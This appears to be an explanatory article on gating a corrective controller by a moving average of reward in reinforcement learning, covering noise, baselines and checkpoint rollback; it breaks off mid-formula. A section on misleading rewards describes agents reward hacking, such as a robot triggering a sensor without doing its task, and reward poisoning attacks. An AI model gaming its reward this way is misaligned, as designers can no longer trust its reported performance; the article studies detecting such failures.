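# Using a moving average of reward to decide when a corrective layer should act

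## What a performance-triggered gate is

A performance-triggered gate turns on a corrective controller when a trained agent starts to do badly and turns it off when the agent recovers. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical score. The score for one time step is the reward, and the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task) is the return. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned for turning observations into actions.

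Engineers usually stop an agent's learning before deploying it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, to recent controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. A policy that no longer learns is called frozen. When a second component can correct its actions, the frozen policy is called the base policy, and the system uses its actions by default.

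The world keeps changing after the policy has stopped learning. Hardware ages, demand shifts with the seasons, and a robot trained in simulation meets friction that was modeled incorrectly. Behdin et al. conclude that an agent which still receives reward after deployment should keep learning from it, and they give commercial examples. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, updates its policy from users' responses about every two hours. The ride-hailing company Lyft lets its system for matching drivers to riders learn while in use, which brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

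An unwanted code suggestion does little harm, but many agents work where mistakes are more serious. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that changes to the policy are often restricted or forbidden once training is over. For example, a self-driving car that starts behaving oddly with a passenger inside should not explore new ways to drive. A corrective layer is a compromise for such cases. It leaves the base policy unchanged and adjusts only its output.

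### The base policy, the corrective layer and the gate

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated robot that runs on two legs in a two-dimensional world and earns reward mainly for speed. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to run with healthy motors, froze it, and then weakened the motors to between 40% and 90% of their strength. The policy receives no signal about the fault and issues the same commands as before in the same situations. The legs push less hard, and the robot slows down.

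The corrective layer proposes a change to each motor command. How much of that change reaches the motors depends on the gate, a single number g that runs from 0 to some maximum:

executed action = base action + g × correction

When g is 0, the base policy runs the robot alone. Suppose it sends one motor a command of 0.50 and the corrective layer proposes adding 0.10. The executed command is 0.55 at g = 0.5 and 0.60 at g = 1. If the motor has dropped to 60% of its strength, those commands produce a push of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the uncorrected command and 0.50 for a healthy motor. The correction therefore recovers part of the loss, and a limit on g restricts how far the layer can change the base policy's command.

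Other designs replace the base action entirely. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. When the arm stalls, a corrector takes full control for 40 steps and then returns control to the model. The trigger depends on time and motion instead of reward, but the arrangement is otherwise the same, with a frozen policy, a second controller, and a rule for when the second controller may act.

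Why not leave the corrective layer on all the time? Mostly because it can do harm. A base policy that has had millions of steps of practice under normal conditions is probably quite good under those conditions, and a change to its actions is then more likely to hurt than to help. Even a well-informed corrector can make things worse. Sheng and his co-authors tried a motion planner with access to the simulator's full state, information that no real robot would have. Acting at every alarm on a hammering task, it lowered the success rate by about fifteen percentage points. (They had not saved the records for individual episodes, so they trust the direction of this result more than its size.)

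For this reason, Jayasinghe and colleagues make "default inactivity" a design requirement, which means the layer should do nothing unless performance has been poor for a while. On a healthy HalfCheetah, their complete system changed the average return by less than 0.5%.

### One cycle of the loop

A performance-triggered gate uses the reward as evidence that things are going badly. In this illustrative example, a robot earns about 10 points a step when healthy, the alarm level is 9, and its motors have just weakened enough to cut the reward to 6. The gate repeats the following cycle at every time step, or every few steps in some systems.

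1. The robot takes a step and a reward arrives. Someone has to have arranged for this. A simulator supplies reward for free, but a robot in the field needs a sensor for whatever the reward measures, such as forward speed.

2. The system updates a running average of the reward. A single bad step means little, since a runner's reward goes up and down within every stride. If the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, it falls from 10 to 9.6 after one weak step, then to 9.24, then to 8.92.

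3. The system compares the average with a reference level, for example what the robot earned before deployment. Here the reference is 10 and the permitted drop is 1 point, so the trigger fires on the third weak step. Real rewards are noisier, and the crossing is rarely this clean.

4. The system also reads a stagnation clock, which counts the steps since the average last improved. After a set number of steps (100 in the HalfCheetah experiments) the trigger fires even if the average never fell below the alarm level. This is meant for declines that are too slow or too shallow for the drop test. In the example the clock has barely started, and the drop test has already done the job.

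5. The gate moves. It may jump straight to its maximum or climb over many steps. When neither test gives a reason for correction, it sinks back towards zero.

6. The executed action changes, because g has changed in the action equation. The robot takes its next step with some correction mixed in, and a new reward arrives.

The reward determines when the corrective layer acts, but it need not determine what the layer does. In the HalfCheetah system, the corrections come from a different signal, the gap between the robot's joint positions and those in a recording of a healthy run. The layer can therefore fail to help either because its corrections are useless or because the trigger doesn't switch it on when it is needed.

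The other feature is that the correction affects the reward used to trigger it. Once the correction is active, the reward measures the combined performance of the base policy and the correction. If the average climbs back to 10, the motors may have recovered, or the correction may be making up for motors that are still just as weak. The average looks the same either way, but withdrawing the correction is right only if the motors have recovered. Otherwise, the problem returns.

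### How this differs from a safety check

A performance-triggered gate is easy to confuse with a safety filter, an older and better-developed way of overriding a controller in robotics. A safety filter checks whether the current state or next action is dangerous, while a performance-triggered gate responds to poor recent results.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for overriding the original controller when the monitor rejects an action. Its running example is a small vehicle on a race track. The designer first specifies that the vehicle must stay between the track boundaries and keep its speed and turning rate within fixed limits. The designer then needs a safety certificate, a function of the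 vehicle's state that defines a region within those constraints where some available control can always keep the vehicle. The filter overrides the controller near the edge of that region, before the vehicle violates a constraint. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, stresses that such a filter checks every command, whether or not an alarm has sounded. The filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error.

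That is a lot to require, and it would not help the weakened runner much. Running slowly breaks no constraint, so a filter built to prevent falls would let every command through. A certificate also holds only for particular dynamics, which weak motors change, so its guarantee may fail when the fault occurs unless the designer allowed for it.

A performance trigger needs no list of dangers and no model of the robot. It detects weak motors, a slippery floor and a heavier body in the same way, as a shortfall in reward. Greenberg and Mannor make the same point about their own reward test, which is entirely external to the agent and requires no knowledge of the policy or the process that generates the rewards.

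The drawback is that the trigger reacts only after reward has been lost. A robot running at full speed towards a ledge earns full reward until it goes over. Subtler faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) disturbed trained HalfCheetah agents in 168 trials and compared two monitors. One tracked reward, and the other measured how well the robot's observations and actions predicted what happened next. The reward monitor detected 44.0% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 184 observation windows. The other monitor detected 89.3%, with a median delay of 42 windows.

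I would not read those figures as a verdict on reward triggers in general.

The second monitor had four channels, any of which could raise the alarm, while the reward monitor had one. The reward monitor also used episode rewards collected over windows, which is likely to be slower than an average updated at every step. The policy partly compensated for some of the missed disturbances, such as moderate sensor noise, and keeping the gate shut is arguably correct when little reward is lost. The delay is a more serious problem, because it makes a performance trigger suitable only for losses that the operator can tolerate for a while. Where a single failure is unacceptable, the system needs a safety filter, with or without a performance trigger.

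### Where the idea comes from

The statistics behind these triggers were developed for quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 to tell ordinary variation in a manufacturing process from a real change. His chart tests each measurement separately, so it catches large shifts quickly and small ones slowly. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations from a target and acting when the total grows too large. Random deviations mostly cancel out, but small deviations in the same direction accumulate. In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed a chart based on a moving average that gives the newest measurements the most weight. The average in the loop above derives directly from his.

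This kind of memory makes detection much faster. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared charts that each gave one false alarm per 500 measurements on average. When the process shifted by one standard deviation, Shewhart's chart took an average of 54.6 measurements to signal the change, while a moving-average chart took about 11. They found that Roberts's and Page's methods perform about equally well, so choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience.

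Researchers later applied both methods to learning systems, including those for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), a 2006 algorithm called Adapt-EvE was the first of its kind to combine a bandit learner with a Page-Hinkley test, a relative of Page's cumulative sum. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) applies such tests to the rewards to decide when the learner should discard its old estimates and start again. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) develops the same combination in modular form, pairing a standard learner with a change detector.

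Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, applied Roberts's chart to the stream of errors made by a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Their detector treats the classifier as a black box and lets the user set the rate of false alarms. The method is still in use, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) includes it in a review of current detectors.

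Unlike these predecessors, a performance-triggered gate responds to an alarm by applying a correction, often gradually, and can remove it later. A factory might instead stop the line, and the bandit and classifier systems typically discard what they have learned. A false alarm should therefore do less harm with a gate, provided the correction is mild.

The standard factory analysis of both charts treats successive measurements as independent, but a robot's rewards are not. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a fixed HalfCheetah agent, each 1,000 steps long, and found correlations between rewards that lasted for hundreds of steps. A run of low rewards may therefore be one stretch of bad luck instead of many separate signs of a fault, and alarm levels copied from a factory table can give far more false alarms than the table indicates.

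## The reward signal and its moving average

The running average in a performance-triggered gate is usually an exponential moving average, or EMA. At every step the system keeps most of the old average and mixes in a little of the new reward:

new average = (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × reward

The smoothing factor ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the newest reward. Jayasinghe and colleagues use ρ = 0.1 on HalfCheetah. Statisticians usually write λ for the same quantity. In some software, the parameter is the weight of the old average instead, so a setting of 0.1 can mean heavy smoothing in one program and almost none in another.

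### How quickly the average responds

Applying the formula repeatedly shows how much each past reward counts. The newest has weight ρ, the one before it ρ(1 − ρ), the one before that ρ(1 − ρ)², and so on. With ρ = 0.1, the first four weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and about 0.073. Each weight is a tenth smaller than the last, so a reward loses half its weight about every six and a half steps. The course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* show that these weights, together with the weight left on the starting value, add up to 1.

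The same weights determine how the EMA responds to a sudden fault. Suppose the mean reward drops and stays down. After n steps, the rewards received since the fault have a combined weight of 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, so the EMA has on average fallen by that fraction of the drop. For ρ = 0.1, this is 65% after 10 steps and 90% after 22.

Suppose a robot earns an average of 5 points a step, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single reward from the mean) of 1. If a fault cuts its mean reward to 4, the EMA falls to about 4.35 after 10 steps and 4.10 after 22.

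The HalfCheetah system checks performance only every 20 steps, which can add up to 19 steps to the delay in detecting a crossing. Jayasinghe and colleagues also limit the average to a 50-step window. This has little effect because in an ordinary EMA with ρ = 0.1, rewards older than 50 steps have a combined weight of about 0.5%.

### How much noise remains

The EMA of a healthy robot still moves around, and the size of that movement limits how small a fault the gate can recognize. The usual measure is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If rewards are independent of each other, the variances of the two terms in the update add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Writing σ for the standard deviation of a single reward and V for the variance of the EMA once it has settled:

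V = (1 − ρ)²V + ρ²σ²

Solving for V gives

V = σ²ρ / (2 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the EMA's variance is σ²/19, the same as that of a plain average of 19 rewards. For the robot with σ = 1, the EMA's standard deviation is 0.23.

Real rewards are rarely independent. A robot that is running slightly badly now will probably be running slightly badly at the next step too, so the old average and the new reward tend to be low together. This adds a third term to the equation, 2ρ(1 − ρ)C, where C is the covariance of the old average and the new reward, a measure of how much they move together. In the simplest model, neighboring rewards have correlation φ, rewards two steps apart have φ², and so on. C is then σ²ρφ / (1 − φ(1 − ρ)), and solving for V again gives the earlier result multiplied by

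(1 + φ(1 − ρ)) / (1 − φ(1 − ρ))

*Asymptotic behavior of the variance of the EWMA statistic for autoregressive processes* (Vermaat, van der Meulen and Does, 2008) gives the same factor as a special case of a more general formula. With φ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5. The EMA's standard deviation rises from 0.23 to 0.71, so it varies as much as a plain average of two independent rewards.

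Correlation between successive rewards makes the one-point fault much harder to detect. Ten steps after the fault, the EMA has fallen to about 4.35. If rewards are normally distributed, a gate that acts whenever the EMA is that low would act on a healthy robot about 0.2% of the time with independent rewards and about 18% of the time with φ = 0.9.

More smoothing reduces the noise but slows the response. The values of ρ below are the four that Jayasinghe and colleagues tried, and the standard deviations are for σ = 1.

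| ρ | Steps to cover 90% of a drop | EMA standard deviation, independent rewards | EMA standard deviation, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the noise by more than half when rewards are independent, but only by about a third when φ = 0.9. It slows the average's response equally in both cases. Averaging reduces noise because independent errors cancel, and a short stretch of correlated rewards contains few independent errors.

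In the HalfCheetah experiments, the choice of ρ made only a moderate difference, and no value was best at every fault severity. One likely reason is that the faults were persistent, so responding 38 steps sooner in a 1,000-step episode affected only a small part of the return. The choice of ρ would probably matter more if faults were brief or if each bad step carried a large penalty.

The simple correlation model may also be too optimistic. With φ = 0.9, the correlation falls below 0.1 after 22 steps, whereas HalfCheetah's rewards stay correlated for hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor also found that the variance of those rewards changed during an episode, and that the correlation between two rewards depended on when they occurred as well as how far apart they were. A single pair of values for σ and φ can't describe such data. Vermaat and colleagues' general formula allows any pattern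 of correlation, but the pattern must stay the same over time.

A more direct method is to run the EMA over recorded healthy episodes and measure how much it varies. This needs no model of the correlations, but it needs enough recordings. When the simple model holds, it makes better use of limited data. In Vermaat and colleagues' comparison, the estimate based on φ was up to two and a half times as efficient as one based on 25 separately measured correlations.

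### Starting the average

An EMA needs a starting value, and a poor choice can cause a false alarm immediately. If the system starts from zero, a healthy robot earning 5 points a step has an average of only 3.26 after 10 steps. Dividing the average by 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵗ, the total weight of the real rewards after t steps, removes this bias. Starting from the first reward also removes the bias, but that reward still has about a third of the total weight 10 steps later, so any noise in it distorts the average.

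The course notes recommend starting the average at the target value, or at the average of some preliminary data if there is no target. For a robot, that means starting at 5. The average then varies less at first, because most of its weight is still on the constant starting value. Its variance after t steps is the settled variance multiplied by 1 − (1 − ρ)²ᵗ, so with independent rewards the standard deviation is 0.10 after one step, compared with 0.23 once the average settles. The notes advise using tighter alarm limits early on to catch a process that was off target from the beginning. For example, if a robot is switched on with a motor already damaged, limits set for the settled average would take longer to detect the problem.

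Tighter limits are risky if rewards in healthy episodes also start low. A runner begins each episode from a standstill and earns little until it gets up to speed. The gate can ignore those early steps, or it can compare them with the same steps of earlier healthy episodes.

### Averaging steps or whole episodes

Some systems average the returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards. This removes most of the start-up problem, since every return includes one start. Returns from separate episodes are also much closer to independent, so the simple variance formula is more likely to apply. However, the average responds slowly. With ρ = 0.1, it needs 22 episodes, or 22,000 steps on HalfCheetah, to cover 90% of a drop. The gate also can't respond to a fault before the episode ends.

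Whole-episode averages also discard information. HalfCheetah's rewards are noisier late in an episode. Greenberg and Mannor found that for some faults, standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with one full episode, or even ten, because the extra data added more noise than evidence.

Greenberg and Mannor's test gives less weight to the steps at which healthy rewards vary most. It estimates these weights from recorded healthy episodes, and about 300 were enough for reasonable results on HalfCheetah. The advantage was largest on Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pendulum upright and the reward at some steps has up to 100,000 times the variance of the reward at others. When they tripled the penalty for using motor force, the weighted test detected the loss of reward in every run, usually within a few episodes, while a test on the plain mean failed to detect it.

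An EMA weights rewards only by how recent they are, so noisy steps can dominate it in the same way. But it is simple and responds within the episode.

### Rewards that follow a stride

Walking and running produce rewards that rise and fall with each stride, and an EMA smooths out only part of this variation. Suppose the reward is a sine wave that repeats every 20 time steps and goes one point above and below its mean. With ρ = 0.1, the EMA goes 0.32 points above and below the mean. If the wave repeats every 50 time steps instead, the EMA goes 0.64 points above and below.

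The simple correlation factor greatly overestimates the noise in the 20-step wave. Neighboring rewards have a correlation of 0.95, which gives a factor of about 13, but the true factor is about 2 because rewards half a stride apart move in opposite directions and partly cancel. An alarm level based only on the correlation between neighbors would therefore be much too low.

If the gate checks every 20 steps and the stride also takes 20 steps, every check falls at the same point in the stride. The readings can then be up to 0.32 too high or too low for the whole run.

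*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a test of a simulated humanoid robot in which the timing of pushes distorted the measured fall rates. The test started many copies of the robot together and pushed them all after the same delay, so every push came at the same point in the stride. A push of 0.5 meters per second appeared to knock over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 meters per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. Testing more robots this way would not have corrected the result, since they would all have been pushed at that same point. When Bora randomized the timing, the figures for walking robots, pooled over four directions, were 3% for the weaker push and 47% for the stronger one.

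A gate can avoid the problem by checking at irregular intervals or by averaging over whole strides. A fixed interval chosen to suit the healthy stride is less reliable, because a fault may change the stride's length.

### When the reward is misleading

So far, we have treated a fall in reward as a sign of worse behavior. This assumption can fail in several ways, and no choice of ρ will fix that.

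The simplest case is a reward that leaves something out. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often give the agent a separate cost signal for harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated robot tasks of this kind. Depending on the task, the robot incurs cost when it hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with the wrong limb or leaves a permitted area. Higher reward typically comes with more cost. A gate that monitors only reward would miss this harm, and its correction could add to it by pushing a slowed robot back above the speed limit.

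An agent can earn a high reward while doing a lot of harm. In an experiment in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), an agent trained without safety constraints earned a high reward but incurred an average cost of about 299. Another method cut the cost to about 35, but its reward fell to −14 and it failed the task, so monitoring cost alone would also have been misleading.

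Even a reward that includes everything important can hide which part is getting worse. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its reward multiplies two scores, one for the energy stored in the plasma and one for the "safety factor", a measure of how the magnetic field lines twist. When the energy target changed, the total reward dropped. The controller restored the energy score first and let the safety-factor error grow for a while. A corrective layer gated on the total reward could therefore act at every change of target, even when nothing was broken, and then back off while one of the two quantities was still getting worse.

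Averages can hide a local failure in the same way. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the program raised the difficulty at every opportunity, even though the robot was not lifting its leg at all. Its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, about one radian, but the program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement. Bora recommends checking the largest error instead and testing the outcome directly, such as whether the foot has left the ground.

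#### Rewards that arrive late

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) uses one in which an agent crosses a grid and earns nothing until it reaches a goal. Suppose an agent repeatedly completes such a task, taking 25 steps each time and earning 1 point at the goal. With ρ = 0.1, its EMA jumps to about 0.11 at each goal and decays to about 0.01 just before the next one. The average therefore loses more than 90% of its value in every episode, even though the agent is performing well. Halfway through an episode, neither a lost agent nor one on course has earned any reward in that episode, so reward can't distinguish them. The system has to average over episodes or use some other measure of progress.

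#### Rewards that are wrong

Majadas and colleagues list faulty sensors, transmission noise and deliberate attacks as sources of incorrect rewards. In their experiments, an attacker reversed the sign of the reward at the goal with a set probability. The agents were still learning, and the false rewards damaged what they had learned. A frozen policy would behave as before, but if 30% of the rewards had the wrong sign, the average reward would fall by 60% and the gate would apply a correction to a robot with nothing wrong with it.

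Other errors keep the gate shut when it should open. A speed sensor stuck at its last healthy reading would cause this, and so would deliberate tampering that raises the reward for bad behavior. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives a small example in which an attacker alters the rewards so that a poor policy looks like the best one. That policy scores 0.11 on the altered rewards but −0.42 on the true ones, on which the best policy scores 0.34. Smoothing would not expose the difference, because the altered rewards are consistent.

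#### Rewards that the agent exploits

An agent may also find a way to earn reward without doing what its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes treating a rising score as a warning sign when an independent assessment of the task gets worse. This can miss cases where the agent exploited the flaw from the start.

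That exception matters most for a gate on a frozen policy, because such a policy will not discover new exploits after deployment but may have learned one in training. If it did, the healthy recordings also contain the exploit, and the EMA looks normal for as long as the exploit works.

Bora's humanoid shows how normal a fault can look when the reward doesn't measure it. During one stage of training, the reward had no term for waist position, and the robot held its waist jammed at its 45-degree limit on every step. It earned a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of cases, while a corrected version earned 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The two rewards are not strictly comparable because the versions had different reward terms, but the robot with the jammed waist did better on every statistic in the log.

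The problem also occurs on real machines. In *Precision at Speed* (2026), a controller for a hydraulic excavator earned reward for moving along a path and was penalized for straying from it. As the designers raised the weight on progress, the controller cut across the path to go faster. They changed the reward so that progress counted for little when the machine was off the path. The new controller reached a comparable speed and kept its error small. Fixing the reward is better than adding a monitor for its flaws, but it has to happen before the policy is frozen.

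A corrective layer that learns from reward after deployment reintroduces the risk of exploits, since it can discover its own. The HalfCheetah system avoids this because its corrections do not come from reward.

### Adding a second signal

These failures come from relying on one number, so one remedy is to monitor a second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward. A gate can do the same by tracking a second EMA, of cost, and raising an alarm when it gets too high.

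Constrained reinforcement learning offers one way to combine reward and cost. The agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit, and a large reward cannot make up for exceeding that limit. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost per episode is below 25. A gate built on the same principle would treat a cost alarm as a problem even when the reward was high.

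The two alarms may need different responses. Low reward is a reason to apply the correction, but high cost with good reward may mean that the correction is doing harm and should be reduced. Costs can also be rare and sudden. A single collision with a cost of 1 moves an EMA with ρ = 0.1 by only 0.1, but a serious collision needs an immediate response, which a safety filter should provide. The cost signal should have its own sensor where possible, because a fault in a shared sensor could corrupt both signals.

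For tasks with late rewards, the most useful second signal is an estimate of progress that reflects what is happening in the task. When Jayasinghe and colleagues applied their system to a robot arm reaching for a target, they used elapsed time as the measure of progress for selecting corrections. This works for scheduling, but elapsed time keeps increasing even when the arm is stuck. A model trained to estimate progress from camera images can detect that the arm has stopped getting closer, although its estimates can also be wrong, particularly in situations unlike those in its training data.

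## Choosing the level to compare against

A moving average of 4.35 points a step is low for a robot that normally earns 5 but not for one that normally earns 4, so the gate needs a reference level. Designers can use the average reward measured in healthy conditions, the highest moving average so far, a slower moving average, or a profile of the expected reward at each point of an episode.

Jayasinghe and colleagues use two of these levels in one paper. Their main equation compares the EMA with the best performance observed so far, and their implementation triggers when the EMA falls 0.30 below its historical maximum. An appendix on healthy robots compares the EMA with a nominal baseline instead. A maximum lies above the average, so the same threshold gives a higher alarm level under the best-so-far rule. The appendix finds that the system barely changes a healthy robot's return, but because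 it uses the nominal baseline, this is weak evidence that the best-so-far rule would affect healthy robots as little.

### A nominal baseline

Jayasinghe and colleagues get a nominal baseline by running the frozen policy in the healthy simulator with several random seeds and averaging the reward. Hafez and colleagues instead calibrate during operation. They take the mean and standard deviation from the episodes before each disturbance and raise an alarm when a later reading is more than three standard deviations from that mean.

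With a fixed baseline, a permanent fault continues to show as a drop in reward, and small losses add up to a larger drop. But the baseline has to be measured in the conditions where the robot will work. The robot from the last section earns 5 points a step, with an EMA standard deviation of 0.23. If the drop threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.69, the alarm level is 4.31, and a healthy robot's EMA is below that about 0.1% of the time. If the 5 came from a simulator and a healthy robot earns only 4.6 on the real floor, its EMA is below the alarm level about 10% of the time.

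Calibrating on the real robot removes this mismatch. But if a motor is already damaged at the start, the baseline includes the effect of that damage, and the gate never detects it.

### The best average so far

A best-so-far level needs no recordings, because the system simply stores the highest value the EMA has reached. This is convenient when nobody knows how much reward the robot should earn, and the level rises if conditions improve. However, it never comes down, even when a high was due to luck.

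The highest of 1,000 independent normal values is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. For an EMA with a standard deviation of 0.23, this makes the reference 0.74 too high, at 5.74. Subtracting the threshold of 0.69 gives an alarm level of 5.05, which is above the healthy robot's average reward of 5.00, so the trigger fires more than half the time when nothing is wrong.

Successive EMA values overlap, so 1,000 steps give fewer than 1,000 independent values. With ρ = 0.1 and independent rewards, neighboring EMA values have a correlation of 0.9. Under a common rule, n such values are equivalent to n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or n/19, independent ones. By that rule, the bias takes roughly 19,000 steps, or 19 HalfCheetah episodes, to reach 0.74. This figure is approximate because the rule was derived for averages. The bias of a maximum probably reaches 0.74 sooner, because a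 brief peak is enough to raise the maximum.

| Healthy steps so far | Effectively independent values | Reference too high by | Share of time below the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | 0.52 | 23% |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 59% |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 0.88 | 80% |

The bias keeps growing, though ever more slowly, so a larger fixed threshold only delays the problem. Real events can also raise the comparison level. If the robot runs downhill for a minute and earns a reward of 6.5, normal running on flat ground will look like a fault from then on. If the corrective layer raises the reward above what the base policy can earn alone, the base policy will look deficient as soon as the gate closes.

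There are several remedies:

- **A windowed maximum** uses the highest EMA of, say, the last 1,000 steps. The bias then stays near 0.52, and the designer can add that amount to the threshold. After 1,000 steps of a fault, though, the healthy values have left the window and the reference falls to the faulty level.
- **A high quantile** replaces the maximum with, for example, the 95th percentile of all EMA values so far. This lies 0.38 above the mean however long the robot runs, which again the designer can add to the threshold. It also stays within the healthy range until faulty readings make up about 95% of the record.
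- **A confidence bound** raises the reference only on good evidence. The system could score each block of 1,000 steps by its average minus two standard errors and keep the highest score. With independent rewards the standard error is 0.032, and after 1,000 blocks the reference is only about 0.04 too high. Correlated rewards need a larger standard error, which the designer can estimate from the spread of the block averages.

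### A rolling baseline

A rolling baseline is a second EMA with a much smaller smoothing factor, such as 0.001 instead of 0.1. The gate compares the fast average with the slow one. Reinforcement learning has long used a similar average to value actions. *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016) describes Schwartz's R-learning algorithm, which updates an average reward at its own rate and subtracts it from each new reward.

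The slow average adjusts to changes in season, surface or load without anyone having to remeasure the baseline. Using it assumes that faults are sudden and that the robot was healthy in the recent past. If a fault makes each step's reward one point lower, the gap between the two EMAs exceeds 0.69, on average, from the 12th step after the fault until about the 370th. By then the slow average has fallen so far that the damaged robot's reward looks normal. A sufficiently slow decline never produces a large gap.

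The system can freeze the slow average while the gate is open so that the average doesn't adapt to the fault. However, a harmless permanent change, such as a move to a rougher floor, may then keep the gate open indefinitely.

### A profile of the episode

A single number is a poor reference when the expected reward changes during an episode, as it does when a runner starts slowly. Greenberg and Mannor estimate the expected reward at each point of an episode from recorded healthy episodes. To reduce noise, they divide HalfCheetah's 1,000 steps into 40 blocks of 25 and average the rewards within each block. A gate could subtract this profile from the rewards and apply the EMA to the differences, which stay around zero in a healthy robot, even at the start.

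A profile can also show damage that the overall average hides. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in the Pendulum task, the mean reward could rise while the rewards at certain important steps fell, and their weighted test detected the change.

Making a separate estimate for each point requires more data. With 100 recorded HalfCheetah episodes, some of the weights in the test were still noisy, while 3,000 episodes gave almost the same results as 10,000.

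Using a profile also assumes that the same step number means the same situation. A robot that has slowed by 10% reaches each part of the task late, so the gate compares its reward with the wrong part of the profile. Jayasinghe and colleagues had this problem with their recording of healthy joint positions. When they increased joint damping or friction, looking up positions by the phase of the stride worked better than looking them up by elapsed time. Looking up a reward profile by phase would probably help too.

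The nominal baseline is the sensible default for a frozen policy with good recordings of healthy operation. The profile is worth the extra data when the reward changes a lot within an episode. The best-so-far level is the hardest of the four to justify unless it includes one of the corrections above.

### When the agent is still learning

A fixed baseline goes out of date if the policy keeps improving. An agent that has learned to earn 7 points a step can lose a quarter of its performance and still beat a baseline of 5. The natural reference for a learning agent is its own earlier performance. The correction is usually different too. The system saves copies of the agent's parameters, called checkpoints, and restores one when learning makes the agent worse.

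*Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a statistical test. The system trains the agent for 30 episodes, pauses learning, and records the returns of 20 evaluation episodes. For each earlier checkpoint, it pairs each of these returns with each of the checkpoint's 20 and calculates the share of the 400 pairs in which the current agent did better. A share near 0.5 means the two are about equally good. If any share is below 0.1, the system restores the checkpoint with the clearest advantage over the current agent. This method, the Mann-Whitney test, does not require normally distributed returns, and the returns in the paper's experiments often had irregular distributions.

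Comparing against every checkpoint risks the best-so-far bias, because one of them may have had a lucky evaluation. The strict threshold mostly prevents this. For two equally good agents, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 is more than four standard deviations below 0.5, and false rollbacks should be rare even with hundreds of checkpoints. However, the strict threshold also makes the test less sensitive. If returns are normal with equal spread, the agent must get worse by about 1.8 standard deviations of its episode return before a comparison with one checkpoint has an even chance of causing a rollback.

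Dasagi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with every training parameter set randomly to between 50% and 150% of its usual value. Rollback improved DDPG, a learning algorithm known to be unstable, on five of the six tasks, but made no significant difference to TD3, a more stable successor. Evaluation used 20 of every 50 episodes, which would take a lot of time on a real robot, although the agent also learned from those episodes. The test results don't show what went wrong, so the agent may repeat the mistake.

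#### Checking each update first

*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2026) presents three rules for checking an update before accepting it. Lookback accepts the new parameters only if their average return in test episodes is at least as high as that of the old ones. Mix-up tests a blend of the old and new parameters against the old. Three-Points tests the old, new and blended parameters and keeps the best. The algorithm re-estimates the old policy's return every round, so one lucky score does not become a permanent standard.

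The method comes with a guarantee if each policy gets enough test episodes. For returns between 0 and B, the required number is

E ≥ (B² / 2ε²) × ln(2T / p)

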